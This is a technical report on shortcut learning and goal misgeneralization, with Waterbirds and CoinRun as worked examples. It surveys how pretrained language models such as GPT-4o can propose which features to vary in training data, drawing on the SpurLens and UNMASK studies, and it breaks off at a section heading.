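# Using language and generative models to propose what to vary in training data and environments

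## Proxies in training data and the choice of what to vary

Language models and image generators can help decide what to vary in another model's training data or simulated environments, to keep that model from learning the wrong thing. A machine-learning model picks up whatever predicts the right answer in its training examples, including features that have nothing to do with the task. For example, *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes a skin lesion classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant when the photograph showed a ruler.

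The ruler is a *proxy*: a feature that goes with the intended label or goal in training but can stop doing so later. A proxy that a trained model has come to rely on is a *shortcut*. This report calls a feature a *confound* when people suspect it is a proxy but don't yet know whether a model relies on it. (Statisticians use the word more narrowly, for a common cause of two things.) If rulers appeared equally often beside harmless and malignant lesions, a model would gain nothing by using them. But somebody has to think of the ruler first. Some recent methods use models already trained on large collections of text and images for that step. It is still unclear whether using these models widens the set of features that training varies or repeats the omissions of the people who design training data.

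Proxies enter a dataset in two ways, according to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024). Some exist in the world, as when waterbirds spend more of their time on water. Others come from how people collected the data. If only the pictures of waterbirds carried a photographer's signature, for example, the signature would predict the class. Both kinds can do harm when models rely on them instead of the intended feature, as models frequently do. A label gives the answer but not how to reach it, and models tend to rely on a proxy that is easier to learn, or less noisy, than the intended feature.

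### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this failure under controlled conditions. They cut birds out of existing photographs, labelled each one a waterbird (such as a gull, pelican or mallard) or a landbird, and pasted it onto a background of either water (ocean or a lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds were on water and 95% of the landbirds were on land, so a program that used only the background could label 95% of the training images correctly.

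*ExMap* (2024), a later paper that uses the dataset, gives the number of training images for each combination of bird and background. The last column below follows from how the dataset was built and shows how a rule based only on the background would score.

| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a background-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
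| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |
| All images | 4,795 | 100% | 95% on average, 0% in the worst group |

*Worst-group accuracy* is a model's lowest accuracy on any combination of class and context. Reporting it prevents high accuracy on a large, easy group from hiding failures on a small one.

Trained networks fall somewhere between the background-only rule and a good birdwatcher. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, in the ordinary way. Its accuracy on new images was 97.3% on average but 60.0% in its worst group. Waterbirds on land count for only 1.2% of the average, so a network could misclassify four in ten of them and lose less than half a percentage point. Training accuracy didn't reveal the problem either. It was 100% in every group, because a network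 of this size can memorize a few dozen exceptions without learning anything general from them. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) also reports a gap for an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, with accuracy of 91.6% on average and 70.8% in the worst group.

### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

Proxies also mislead agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a reward. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the character starts at the far left of a level, dodges obstacles, and collects a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels and rewarded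 them only for the coin. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran and jumped competently but generally ignored the coin and headed for the end of the level.

An agent heading for the end of a level will sometimes hit a coin by accident, so its success rate needs to be compared with a baseline. In the replication *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%, a difference that could come merely from skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and found that their agent's rewards hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues, however, found that their agents missed the coin slightly less often than a policy blind to it would, so the agents may have learned some of the intended goal.

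"Reach the end" is too simple a description of what the agents had learned instead. Langosco and colleagues looked at the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, and found that its estimates peaked near the end wall and that the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. Its movements followed "go right" while its critic's estimates were highest near the wall, so one agent had learned two different proxies.

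Training scores could not have revealed any of this. Shah and colleagues point out that two functions can both do well on the training data but differ on later data, so the training score cannot show which one a network has learned. In CoinRun, "get the coin" and "reach the end" earned the same reward on all 100,000 levels, and a million more of the same kind would have added no evidence. Which function is learned depends on the inductive biases of the network and the training algorithm, and partly on chance, such as the random numbers used to start training. Waterbirds is a milder case, because 240 of its images do separate bird type from background.

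When the learner is an agent, researchers call this failure *goal misgeneralization*. In new circumstances the agent keeps its skills but behaves as if it were pursuing a different goal. The term excludes two other kinds of failure. In one, the agent loses its capabilities in a new setting and gets stuck or flails, which is usually less dangerous than competently pursuing the wrong goal. In the other, the agent learns the reward its designers wrote, but that reward is badly written, whereas the reward in CoinRun was correct throughout. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and Shah and colleagues do not require the system to represent a goal internally.

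Predicting the outcome remains a research problem. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict its behaviour elsewhere. It uses more than 100 training pipelines and tests the agents from each in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

### Breaking the link

The direct remedy is to vary the proxy independently of the answer. *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization* (2021) gives a short explanation of why this works. Suppose an image depends on relevant properties *x*, such as the bird's shape, and irrelevant properties *e*, such as the scene behind it, and let *y* be the label. If *y* is independent of *e* in training, so that P(*y* | *e*) = P(*y*), then minimizing the error encourages predictions that don't depend on *e*. The Waterbirds dataset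 is far from meeting this condition, since waterbirds make up 23% of the training images overall, but 85% of those with water backgrounds and under 2% of those with land backgrounds. Assigning backgrounds at random would bring the share to about 23% for both backgrounds. The background would then be a *factor of variation*, a property that changes during training and carries no information about the class.

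Practitioners vary training data in three main ways, which differ in where the change happens. *Data augmentation* alters an existing observation, such as by cropping or recolouring a photograph. *Domain randomization* changes the simulator that produces the observations, training the learner across randomly drawn settings so that it does not depend on any one of them. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (2020) distinguishes these two by whether the change comes after or before the simulator renders the image. *Procedural generation* acts earlier still, using a program with random inputs to build whole levels or scenes.

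Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) gave the second method its name in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. They wanted to train a network only on crude simulated pictures and have it locate objects on a real table. For each picture they randomized the textures of the table, floor, background and robot, the number and position of lights, the camera's position and field of view, the objects' positions, the distracting items on the table and the noise in the image. They hoped that with enough variety the real world would look like one more variation, and the network did locate real objects to within about 1.5 cm on average. They chose what to vary themselves and deliberately left some things out. They considered clutter on the simulated floor unnecessary, although cables lay on the real one, and they fixed the height of the table.

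Procedural generation produces far more variety than anyone could create by hand. In Procgen, a suite of 16 games that includes CoinRun, programs vary the layout of a level, its artwork, and where and when characters appear. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) found that agents needed as many as 10,000 levels before they did as well on new levels as on familiar ones. The CoinRun agents that ignored the coin had trained on 100,000 levels. Those levels varied in nearly everything except the coin's position, so the agents learned to run and jump but did not learn that the coin was the goal.

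### How much variation is enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained CoinRun agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at finding the coin, and larger shares helped more. Shah and colleagues instead varied the range of positions, and found that spreading coins over the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for an agent to find coins placed anywhere.

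Neither figure is a general rule. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues note in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) that 2% was the smallest nonzero share the original study tried. They tested shares as small as one level in 100,000 in three maze games of their own. With ordinary domain randomization, agents in two of the games followed the proxy until about 10% of levels separated it from the goal. In the third, 1% was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found something similar in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. The cheese could appear anywhere within a region in one corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until that region was quite large.

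Including a few levels where the proxy and the goal differ can fail to stop an agent from learning the proxy. Let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let α be the share of such levels. An agent that follows the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on each of these levels and nothing on the others, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops short of the optimum, say within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the proxy-following agent is also within ε of the optimum, so training can produce it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem along these lines. It shows only that this outcome is possible, but the thresholds in their experiments fit it.

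They also tested methods that find the levels on which an agent falls furthest short of the best achievable score and train on those more often. In the game where the cheese usually sits in a corner, all of these methods succeeded when 1% of levels were separating, while plain randomization needed 10%. Such a search can amplify a rare variation only if it can find or create that variation. When the starting supply contained no separating levels, the search could succeed only if its random edits could move the cheese and so create some.

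### Who writes the list

Every remedy so far depends on someone having listed what to vary. The need to move the coin is obvious once an agent has run past it. Sagawa and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to as much as 86.0% with a method that concentrates training on whichever group currently does worst, but they had to define the groups using prior knowledge that backgrounds mislead. Yadav and colleagues, who also knew from the start to vary the backgrounds, reached 92.5% by repainting them with an image generator and adding further training steps.

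Outside benchmarks, that knowledge is often missing. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), which looks for shortcuts inside trained vision models, notes that the misleading attribute is often unknown and that new annotations can be costly. Shah and colleagues describe anticipating all the relevant kinds of variety before deployment as a core difficulty, and note that people fail at it even in image classification. Their examples include a pneumonia detector that responded to which hospital had taken the X-ray. They also point to conditions so constant that nobody thinks of them as features, such as the absence of a pandemic in the data of a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurant tables.

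The list of features to guard against does not have to be exact, which makes the problem more tractable. In a side experiment, Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to tell blond hair from dark in celebrity portraits, where gender was a proxy for hair color. Ordinary training, even with a strong penalty against overfitting, left worst-group accuracy at 37.8%. Naming gender as the feature to guard against raised it to 86.7%. When they replaced gender with "wearing lipstick" and four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses and smiling, worst-group accuracy was still 78.9%. The substitute list kept most of the improvement because wearing lipstick correlates with gender.

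One might hope to get lists of that quality from a pretrained language model. Given a description of the task and the data, it can return candidate features in seconds, and listing forty takes little more work than listing four. Its training text covers radiology, robotics and bird photography, a wider range than almost any one designer knows well. But people wrote that text, and if none of them thought a feature worth mentioning, the model may leave it out too. The *proposer* is whoever draws up the list, whether a person, a model or both together, and a *blind spot* is a proxy that the proposer does not name.

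## What it means for a set of proposed variations to cover a proxy

A list of proposed variations protects a model only if the resulting training data separates the proxies from the label. *Coverage* is the share of actual proxies for which this happens. Let B be the set of all proxies in the training set, as judged by the settings in which people intend to use the model. A proxy *b* in B is covered if, after all the proposed variations are applied, it carries no information about the label *y*, so that P(*y* | *b*) = P(*y*). If B contains ten proxies and the variations break the link between six of them and the label, coverage is 60%.

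Agents need a version of this definition for goals. Abdel Sadek and colleagues say a level distinguishes a proxy goal from the true goal if some policy that is optimal for the proxy scores more than a set amount below the best achievable on the true goal. A maze with the cheese in its usual corner doesn't distinguish going to the corner from reaching the cheese. A variation covers a proxy goal if it puts enough distinguishing levels into training, and the number needed varies by environment.

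Coverage is hard to measure outside benchmarks with planted proxies because nobody has the full set B, which is also why a proposer is needed. The figure also depends on how finely one counts, since "background" could be one proxy or several (water, bamboo, the horizon line). Coverage describes the data and does not establish which proxies a trained network uses. A network may never learn to use a proxy that the variations missed, or it may keep using one that they have only partly separated from the label.

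### Ranges, lists and new names

"Choosing what to vary" can refer to three tasks. One is setting the range of a known factor, such as how slippery a simulated floor should be or how far to rotate an image. Another is picking factors from a fixed list. The third is naming a factor that nobody had listed, and only this task can remove a blind spot.

Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020) give an example of picking from a list in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*. Their algorithm starts with ten standard image transformations, including changes of brightness, hue and rotation. For each one, it trains a classifier to tell which source, or *domain*, an image came from, and it keeps the transformations that make this hardest. They tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The algorithm picked hue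 and translation, and test accuracy rose from 17.1% to 74.1%. This is about the best one could expect, because a quarter of the digits are mislabelled by design.

None of the ten transformations, however, adds a ruler beside a harmless skin lesion. Ilse and colleagues acknowledge that writing the list takes prior knowledge, and they knew of no method for learning suitable transformations from observational data alone. A system that sets ranges better than an engineer, or picks better from an engineer's list, may be very useful, but its success isn't evidence that it can propose something new to vary.

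### From naming a factor to varying it

Once a factor has been named, someone still has to be able to change it without changing anything else that matters. This is hardest when the factor nearly always occurs with another attribute, which is also when varying it separately is most needed. A generator learns to change one attribute alone from examples in which the two don't occur together, and those examples are rare.

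*Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) tested this with images of digits whose label, colour and background colour took fixed combinations 95% of the time. Line thickness was also correlated with the label. A classifier trained normally on these images scored 43.3% on test images without the correlations. Adding training images from a conditional GAN, an older type of image generator, lowered the score to 30.7%. Adding images from the researchers' own generator, which they trained with extra penalties for changing the wrong attribute, raised it to 92.4%. The researchers already knew the relevant factors, so the difference came from how well each generator could vary them.

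In simulated environments, getting the reward right is often the hard part. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that once designers identify levels that distinguish the proxy from the true goal, they can train on them, and that the reward still favours the true goal in those levels. They note that in practice a reward function may be wrong in these unusual cases.

The factor must also vary independently of the label, and producing more variety does not guarantee this. *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (2020) notes that images sampled from a generator without any intervention follow the same joint distribution as the training data. If 95% of the waterbirds in the training data are on water, about 95% of the generated ones will be too. Adding noise to a factor can also leave it correlated with the label. *Self-Supervised Disentanglement by Leveraging Structure in Data Augmentations*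 (2023) distinguishes a *shift* intervention, which adds noise to a factor's existing value, from a *perfect* intervention, which replaces the value with one that is independent of everything else. If photographs of waterbirds are bluer than photographs of landbirds, shifting every picture's hue by a small random amount leaves the waterbirds bluer on average, while assigning each picture a random hue removes the average difference.

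Ilse and colleagues give a formal condition under which altering finished images works as well as intervening in the world. Suppose a process *f* produces an image from features *h*<sub>d</sub>, which depend on the domain, and *h*<sub>y</sub>, which depend on the label. An augmentation simulates an intervention if

aug(*f*(*h*<sub>d</sub>, *h*<sub>y</sub>)) = *f*(do(*h*<sub>d</sub>), *h*<sub>y</sub>),

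where "do" means setting a feature from outside. In other words, editing the photograph must give the same result as changing the scene before taking it, with everything that depends on the label left alone. Rotating a digit meets the condition if the domains differ only in angle. Pasting a bird onto a new background meets it only if the cut is clean and no trace of the old scene remains. In practice, as the researchers concede, there is usually no way to check that an augmentation has changed all of *h*<sub>d</sub> and none of *h*<sub>y</sub>.

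Partial coverage can still help. In a synthetic test with five spurious dimensions and five useful ones, adding noise to all five spurious dimensions matched the error of a model given only the useful ones. Adding noise to three of the five still gave lower error than training without augmentation, even when some useful dimensions also received noise.

### How far extra copies weaken a proxy

Suppose a dataset has two classes and two backgrounds, and the background matches the class in 95% of images. A designer keeps every original image and adds one copy of each with a background drawn at random. The copies match half the time, so the match rate falls to (0.95 + 0.50)/2 = 72.5%. With four copies of each image, it falls to (0.95 + 4 × 0.50)/5 = 59%. With *k* copies it is 0.5 + 0.45/(*k* + 1), which never reaches 50%. The designer could reach 50% by discarding the originals, or by keeping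 them and adding one copy of each with the *opposite* background, since the originals match 95% of the time and those copies match 5%.

The background is still uncovered at 59% by the strict definition, though a practitioner might reasonably set a tolerance. Weakening a correlation generally helps. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that a shortcut is easier to learn when its correlation with the label is stronger. In a small experiment in *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning*, Truong and Truong (2026) gave the training images in a ten-class dataset coloured borders that matched the class at different rates, then tested on images without borders. Accuracy was 10.2%, no better than guessing, when the border always matched, and rose to 58.5% at a 95% match, 74.8% at 80% and 78.2% at 50%.

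But a weaker correlation may not remove the shortcut, partly because a network's use of a feature doesn't depend only on how well the feature predicts the label. It also depends on how easily the network can extract the feature, which Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call *availability* in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They trained a standard image network on images containing a circle and a square, each with a colour that indicated the class. The network relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable guide to the class. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the animal does, so a network may keep using them even after they become poor predictors of the label.

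A network may use the background even when the bird alone is enough to determine the label. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, trace this to ordinary training, which tends towards solutions that classify every training example by a wide margin using small weights. A strong, easily read shortcut lets the model do this for most examples, and it can use noise to memorize the exceptions. The researchers trained a linear model on 1,000 examples in which the shortcut matched the label 90% of the time and another feature always matched it. The model reached 100% accuracy in training but less than 40% on a test set where the shortcut's relationship to the label was reversed. Their proof requires the exceptions to make up less than a tenth of the data, so it does not show that the same thing must happen when the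 shortcut matches the label 72.5% or 59% of the time.

The order in which a network learns features may also matter. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove that a small network trained in the standard way first learns a simple spurious feature, which then suppresses the more complex intended one. The full proof covers only cases where the share of exceptions to the spurious correlation shrinks toward zero. When that share is fixed, they have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the intended rule but also keeps the spurious feature.

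### Two proposers with overlapping misses

How much a language model adds to a human designer's list depends on whether it misses the same things. Draw a proxy at random from B, and let *D* equal 1 if the designer misses it and 0 otherwise. Let *M* do the same for the model. Suppose each misses a proxy with probability *q*. The covariance of *D* and *M* is P(both miss) − *q*², and each has variance *q*(1 − *q*), so if the correlation between them is *r*,

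P(both miss) = *q*² + *r* *q*(1 − *q*).

Suppose the designer and the model each miss a proxy with probability *q* = 0.3. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.09. If their misses have a correlation of *r* = 0.6, that probability rises to 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.216. Dividing by *q* gives the share of the designer's misses that the model also misses. The model catches the remaining (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*), which is 70% when misses are independent and 28% when the correlation is 0.6. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any real designer or model.

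| Correlation between misses | Both miss | Designer's misses that the model catches | Proxies that at least one names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 70% | 91.0% |
| 0.3 | 15.3% | 49% | 84.7% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 28% | 78.4% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 0% | 70.0% |

The last column is an upper limit on coverage, because the pair may name a factor that nobody can vary properly. A weaker proposer can also find more of what the designer missed than a stronger one. If a model misses 60% of all proxies but its misses are independent of the designer's, it catches 40% of the proxies the designer missed, compared with 28% for the stronger model, whose misses are correlated with the designer's.

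Two proposers' misses can correlate even if neither learned from the other, because some proxies are harder to think of. Suppose each proposer has a 0.1 probability of missing any given proxy in an easier three-quarters of the set and a 0.9 probability for any in the harder quarter, with independent misses within each group. Each proposer still misses 30% of the proxies overall, but both miss the same 21%, which is a correlation of about 0.57. A later section takes up the empirical question of whether the misses of real models and designers overlap this much.

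### The cost of proposing too much

A longer list of factors is less likely to miss a proxy, but extra factors use up training and can even undo the benefit of the others. If the designer of the earlier dataset with a 95% match varies ten factors one at a time, with four copies of each image for each factor, every original has 40 copies, but only four of them have a new background. The background's match with the class is then (37 × 0.95 + 4 × 0.50)/41, or about 91%, compared with 59% when the background was the only factor varied.

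Varying all the factors at once in every copy avoids this dilution but makes the task harder to learn. When Ilse and colleagues applied all their augmentations together instead of only the selected ones, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 70.5% on rotated digits and from 74.9% to 58.8% on a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Training with no augmentation did better than this, at 85.7% and 67.1%. On the coloured digits, applying all the augmentations gave 65.4%, below the selected ones but far above the 17.1% without any. They suggest that some combinations destroyed features the task needed. For example, animals and people are usually upright, so random rotation removes a helpful cue even though the label stays correct. Checking that a variation preserves the label is therefore not enough.

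Backgrounds, the standard example of a proxy, can also be legitimate evidence. *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations* (Gao, Sagawa and colleagues, 2023) studied photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, where the animal is often blurred or half hidden. The number of trees in a scene is no general guide to the species, but whether the scene is savanna or forest is, because wild African elephants don't live in Guatemala. The researchers pasted animals onto new backgrounds and tested on cameras absent from training. They scored the results by macro F1, which balances missed animals against false identifications and weights all species equally. They did the same with recordings of bird calls, mixing each call into background sound taken either from any region or only from the call's own region.

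| Training data | Wildlife cameras, F1 | Bird calls, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No augmentation | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any background | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Only backgrounds from suitable places | 36.5 | 37.8 |

Indiscriminate variation was still better than none, but it achieved only part of the available gain. Gao and colleagues prove, for a linear model, that more data does not remove this shortfall. If training randomizes every feature that differs between domains, the excess error is τ²γ²‖β‖²/(1 + γ²), where β holds the weights of the useful domain features, τ² measures how much domains differ, and γ² is the ratio of τ² to the variation within a domain. This error does not depend on the number of training domains, so adding cameras does not reduce it. The excess error does shrink towards zero as domains are added if training randomizes only the spurious features.

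Which features are spurious also depends on where people will use the model. Nguyen, Chen and Nguyen (2023), in *Leveraging Habitat Information for Fine-grained Bird Identification*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognize bird species, using some images of birds pasted into habitats where they don't live. On two datasets, this lowered accuracy by 0.55 and 1.02 percentage points on ordinary photographs but raised it by 2.86 and 4.00 points on photographs with the background blacked out. Pasting birds into habitats that suited them raised accuracy on ordinary photographs by 0.23 and 0.83 points. A request for "possible confounds in bird photographs" wouldn't give a proposer enough information to choose between these two treatments.

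*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) estimates how much each attribute affects the label, rather than sorting attributes into spurious and useful. It then trains the classifier to respond to each attribute by about that amount, which is zero for a purely spurious one. The estimates are least reliable when an attribute and the label are strongly correlated, but the researchers prove that, in a simplified setting, only the ranking of the effects needs to be right. Someone still has to supply the attributes and label them in the training data.

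## Asking a language model to list likely confounds

The simplest way to use a language model as a proposer is to ask it for a list. The request can give only the name of the task or class, so that the answer draws on whatever the model's training text contained about such things. It can also include examples from the dataset, which may reveal oddities of that particular collection. A model could plausibly name the ruler beside the skin lesions without seeing any photographs, because dermatologists write about measuring lesions. A photographer's signature that appears on only one class of bird would be much harder to guess. (ASPIRE, another method, starts from the images a learner gets wrong.)

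### Listing from a class name

In *SpurLens*, Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025) used class names to look for shortcuts in multimodal models, which answer questions about images. They asked GPT-4 to list objects or background elements that commonly appear in images of a class such as fire hydrants. Each item had to be physical, visible and not part of the object. They started with 32 candidates per class and used GPT-4's answers to screening questions to remove parts of the object (a laptop's screen), things an object detector cannot outline (sunlight) and obscure words (liana).

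To test the remaining candidates, they ran an object detector over photographs of the class and ranked them by the detector's confidence that the candidate was present. They then asked the multimodal model whether an object of the class appeared in each of the 50 or 100 photographs at either end of the ranking. The difference in accuracy between the two groups is the candidate's *gap*. They ran the same comparison on photographs without an object of the class, where a "yes" is a hallucination. For each class they reported the candidate with the largest gap.

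All five models tested did worse without the accompanying feature, by between 5.9 and 20.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o-mini had the largest drop, from 88.0% to 67.6% accuracy on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The features also made the models roughly 5 to 26 times more likely to report an object that wasn't there. The newest model, Qwen3.5 from 2026, still had accuracy gaps of about 10 to 14 points.

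Reporting the largest of many gaps inflates the figures somewhat, because the size of the largest gap is partly due to chance, but the gaps did exceed a random baseline. When people labelled the photographs for 20 pairs of object and cue, the gaps calculated from their labels correlated at 0.988 with the automatic ones.

There is some evidence that a language model widens the search. An earlier method that relied on people to identify spurious cues found none for nearly two-thirds of ImageNet's classes. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SpurLens always returns its best candidate, however weak. But the earlier method could detect only a few cues per class, whereas a language model can suggest dozens.

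The form of the request limits what the list can contain. Asking for physical objects rules out blur, camera angle, image resolution and lighting, any of which could be a proxy. Even among physical objects, the list can be narrow. For howler monkeys, GPT-4o listed 28 things, including moss, fallen logs, bananas and bamboo. Nearly all of them would appear in a forest, and the list has no fence or cage, although people also photograph monkeys in zoos.

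### A filter that can discard the strongest proxies

In one screening question, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether all or almost all members of the class have the feature, and they dropped the candidate if it answered yes. A later screening prompt, which gave "train" and "railroad" as an example, removed pairs that nearly always appear together. This can discard real confounds, because a classifier that recognizes trains by their rails has learned a shortcut and may fail on a train in a museum.

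Suppose half the images in a dataset show trains, and rails appear in a share *c* of the train images and a share *n* of the others. A rule that answers "train" whenever it detects rails is correct for (*c* + 1 − *n*)/2 of the images. If *n* is 5%, the rule's accuracy is 77.5% when rails appear with 60% of trains and 96.5% when they appear with 98%. The filter would keep the weaker proxy and drop the stronger one. With the stronger proxy, only 20 of every 1,000 train images lack rails, few enough for a large network to memorize.

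SpurLens uses the filter because it needs photographs without the feature to make its comparison. If only 20 of 1,000 train photographs lack rails, at least 30 of the 50 photographs in a "without rails" group would contain rails. Hosseini and colleagues say they put precision ahead of completeness, and that filtering probably reduced the largest gaps they could find.

By their algebra, average accuracy could hide a large drop in accuracy on images without such a cue. If α is the share of the object's images that lack the cue, average accuracy is lower than accuracy with the cue by α times the drop. With α at 2%, a 50-point drop lowers the average by only one point.

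Someone choosing what to vary in training should treat the shortage of counterexamples as a reason to make some. But simply dropping the filter would let through features a classifier ought to use, such as a laptop's screen, which is part of what makes it a laptop. Laptops nearly always have screens, just as trains nearly always appear with rails, so co-occurrence doesn't show which feature is the confound. It would be more useful to ask whether the object would still belong to the class without the feature, as a train would without rails.

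### Listing from the data

A gap that SpurLens measures is also only a correlation. A hydrant in a warehouse may be smaller or more dimly lit than one on a street, so the missing street may not be the cause of the error. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) make this criticism and try to avoid the problem in their system, which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers.

UNMASK gives GPT-4o batches of 40 training examples and asks for up to five recurring superficial patterns. The examples are unlabeled so that GPT-4o can't build the answers into its patterns. GPT-4o must write each pattern as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text, so the researchers can run it on the whole sample of 5,000 examples. One pattern, for instance, tests whether two sentences share more than two words.

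One of the datasets, MNLI, contains pairs of sentences, and the classifier must decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Another, CivilComments, contains online comments labelled as toxic or not. Most of the proposals were duplicates, had faulty code or failed the later tests.

| Stage | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates from GPT-4o | 625 | 1,695 |
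| Left after removing duplicates | 395 | 506 |
| Code matches the description | 301 | 418 |
| Left after merging tests that pick out similar examples | 172 | 223 |
| Kept after statistical tests and ranking | 10 | 10 |
| BERT relies on the pattern | 9 | 10 |
| RoBERTa relies on the pattern | 6 | 10 |

A pattern passes the statistical tests only if it is associated with a label in one part of the sample and again in a held-out part. Ravuru and Srivastava then kept the ten highest-scoring patterns. They chose that number, so it does not show how many confounds the data contain.

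To test whether a classifier uses a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. A second language model checks the answer without seeing the original label. If the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated label, by more than three percentage points on average, the pattern counts as a shortcut. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label.

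The last two rows of the table give the results for BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained as classifiers. On MNLI, both relied on word overlap as a sign of entailment and on words such as "never" as a sign of contradiction. Researchers had described both biases by 2019, and their papers may well have been in GPT-4o's training data. Rediscovering these biases shows that the system works, but it is weak evidence that a language model can find something people haven't already found.

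A contrast between words such as "always" in the first sentence and "never" in the second was the only pattern that failed for both classifiers. It had the strongest statistical association of all ten, with an odds ratio of 10. Removing it lowered the predicted probability by 7.4 points, but the test had only 27 usable pairs and, by the researchers' estimate, about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of that size. The researchers think the classifiers don't use the pattern, but it could also be a shortcut that the test was too small to confirm.

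UNMASK has its own version of the SpurLens filter. It discards any pattern that appears in more than 90% of the examples with a given label, on the grounds that such a pattern is probably part of the label's definition. The pattern "more than two shared words" appeared in 88.5% of the entailment examples and had the largest effect of the ten MNLI patterns, at 15 points. If it had been slightly more common, the filter would have discarded it before it was tested.

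### What the data adds and what still goes missing

Looking at data can reveal correlations that nobody would guess from a description of the task. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stages of UNMASK on RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences between AI responses. In one subset, responses that named a Harry Potter house were more likely to be preferred (odds ratio 3.6). They attribute this to noise in the topics covered, but a model trained on that subset could still learn the correlation.

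One experiment on CivilComments compared GPT-4o's proposals with simpler ways of finding patterns. For each method, the patterns defined groups of examples, and BERT's final layer was retrained on data balanced across those groups. Balancing weakens the link between pattern and label by selecting among existing examples instead of making new ones.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
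| None (ordinary training) | 59.0% |
| Single-word statistics | 64.8% |
| GPT-4o's proposals without statistical checks | 65.1% |
| Single-word statistics with the same checks | 68.2% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% |

GPT-4o's list was barely better than counting words until the tests removed its bad proposals. With the same tests applied to both, its proposals beat single-word statistics by 3.7 points. The final accuracy was close to the 70.1% that earlier researchers had obtained with groups labelled by hand. But the advantage depends on the training method. With a different method for reducing bias, UNMASK scored 66.0%, below the 69.3% for single-word statistics.

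The ten best single words were all insults, whereas UNMASK's ten patterns covered six of the eight identities that the dataset's annotators had marked, such as Muslim, Black and LGBTQ, but missed "male" and "female". Even a topic as familiar as gender can therefore be missing from the final list. Pruning kept only ten of 1,695 candidates, so it can drop a proxy even if the proposer named it.

A line of code can count words or bullet points, but it can't easily detect topic, writing style or a subtle assumption, so the list leaves out proxies of these kinds. In another RewardBench2 subset, none of 95 candidates passed the statistical tests. Ravuru and Srivastava point out that this could mean the subset has no superficial patterns or has patterns their code can't express.

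The system can also confirm patterns that aren't spurious, because the editing test shows only that a classifier relies on a feature, not whether it should. On CivilComments, the pattern with the largest effect was derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing them lowered BERT's predicted probability of toxicity by about 67 percentage points. But insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, and a classifier that ignored them would be less accurate.

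For film reviews, GPT-4o proposed words such as "excellent" and "terrible", which passed the statistical tests because they express the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect. Thirteen of these patterns, across two datasets, were common enough for the editing test, and by its standard BERT relied on none of them. When an edit removed "terrible" but left the review negative, the classifier could evidently still recognize it as negative. The editing test therefore ruled out these false proposals but not the derogatory words.

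### Recognizing a confounder someone else has named

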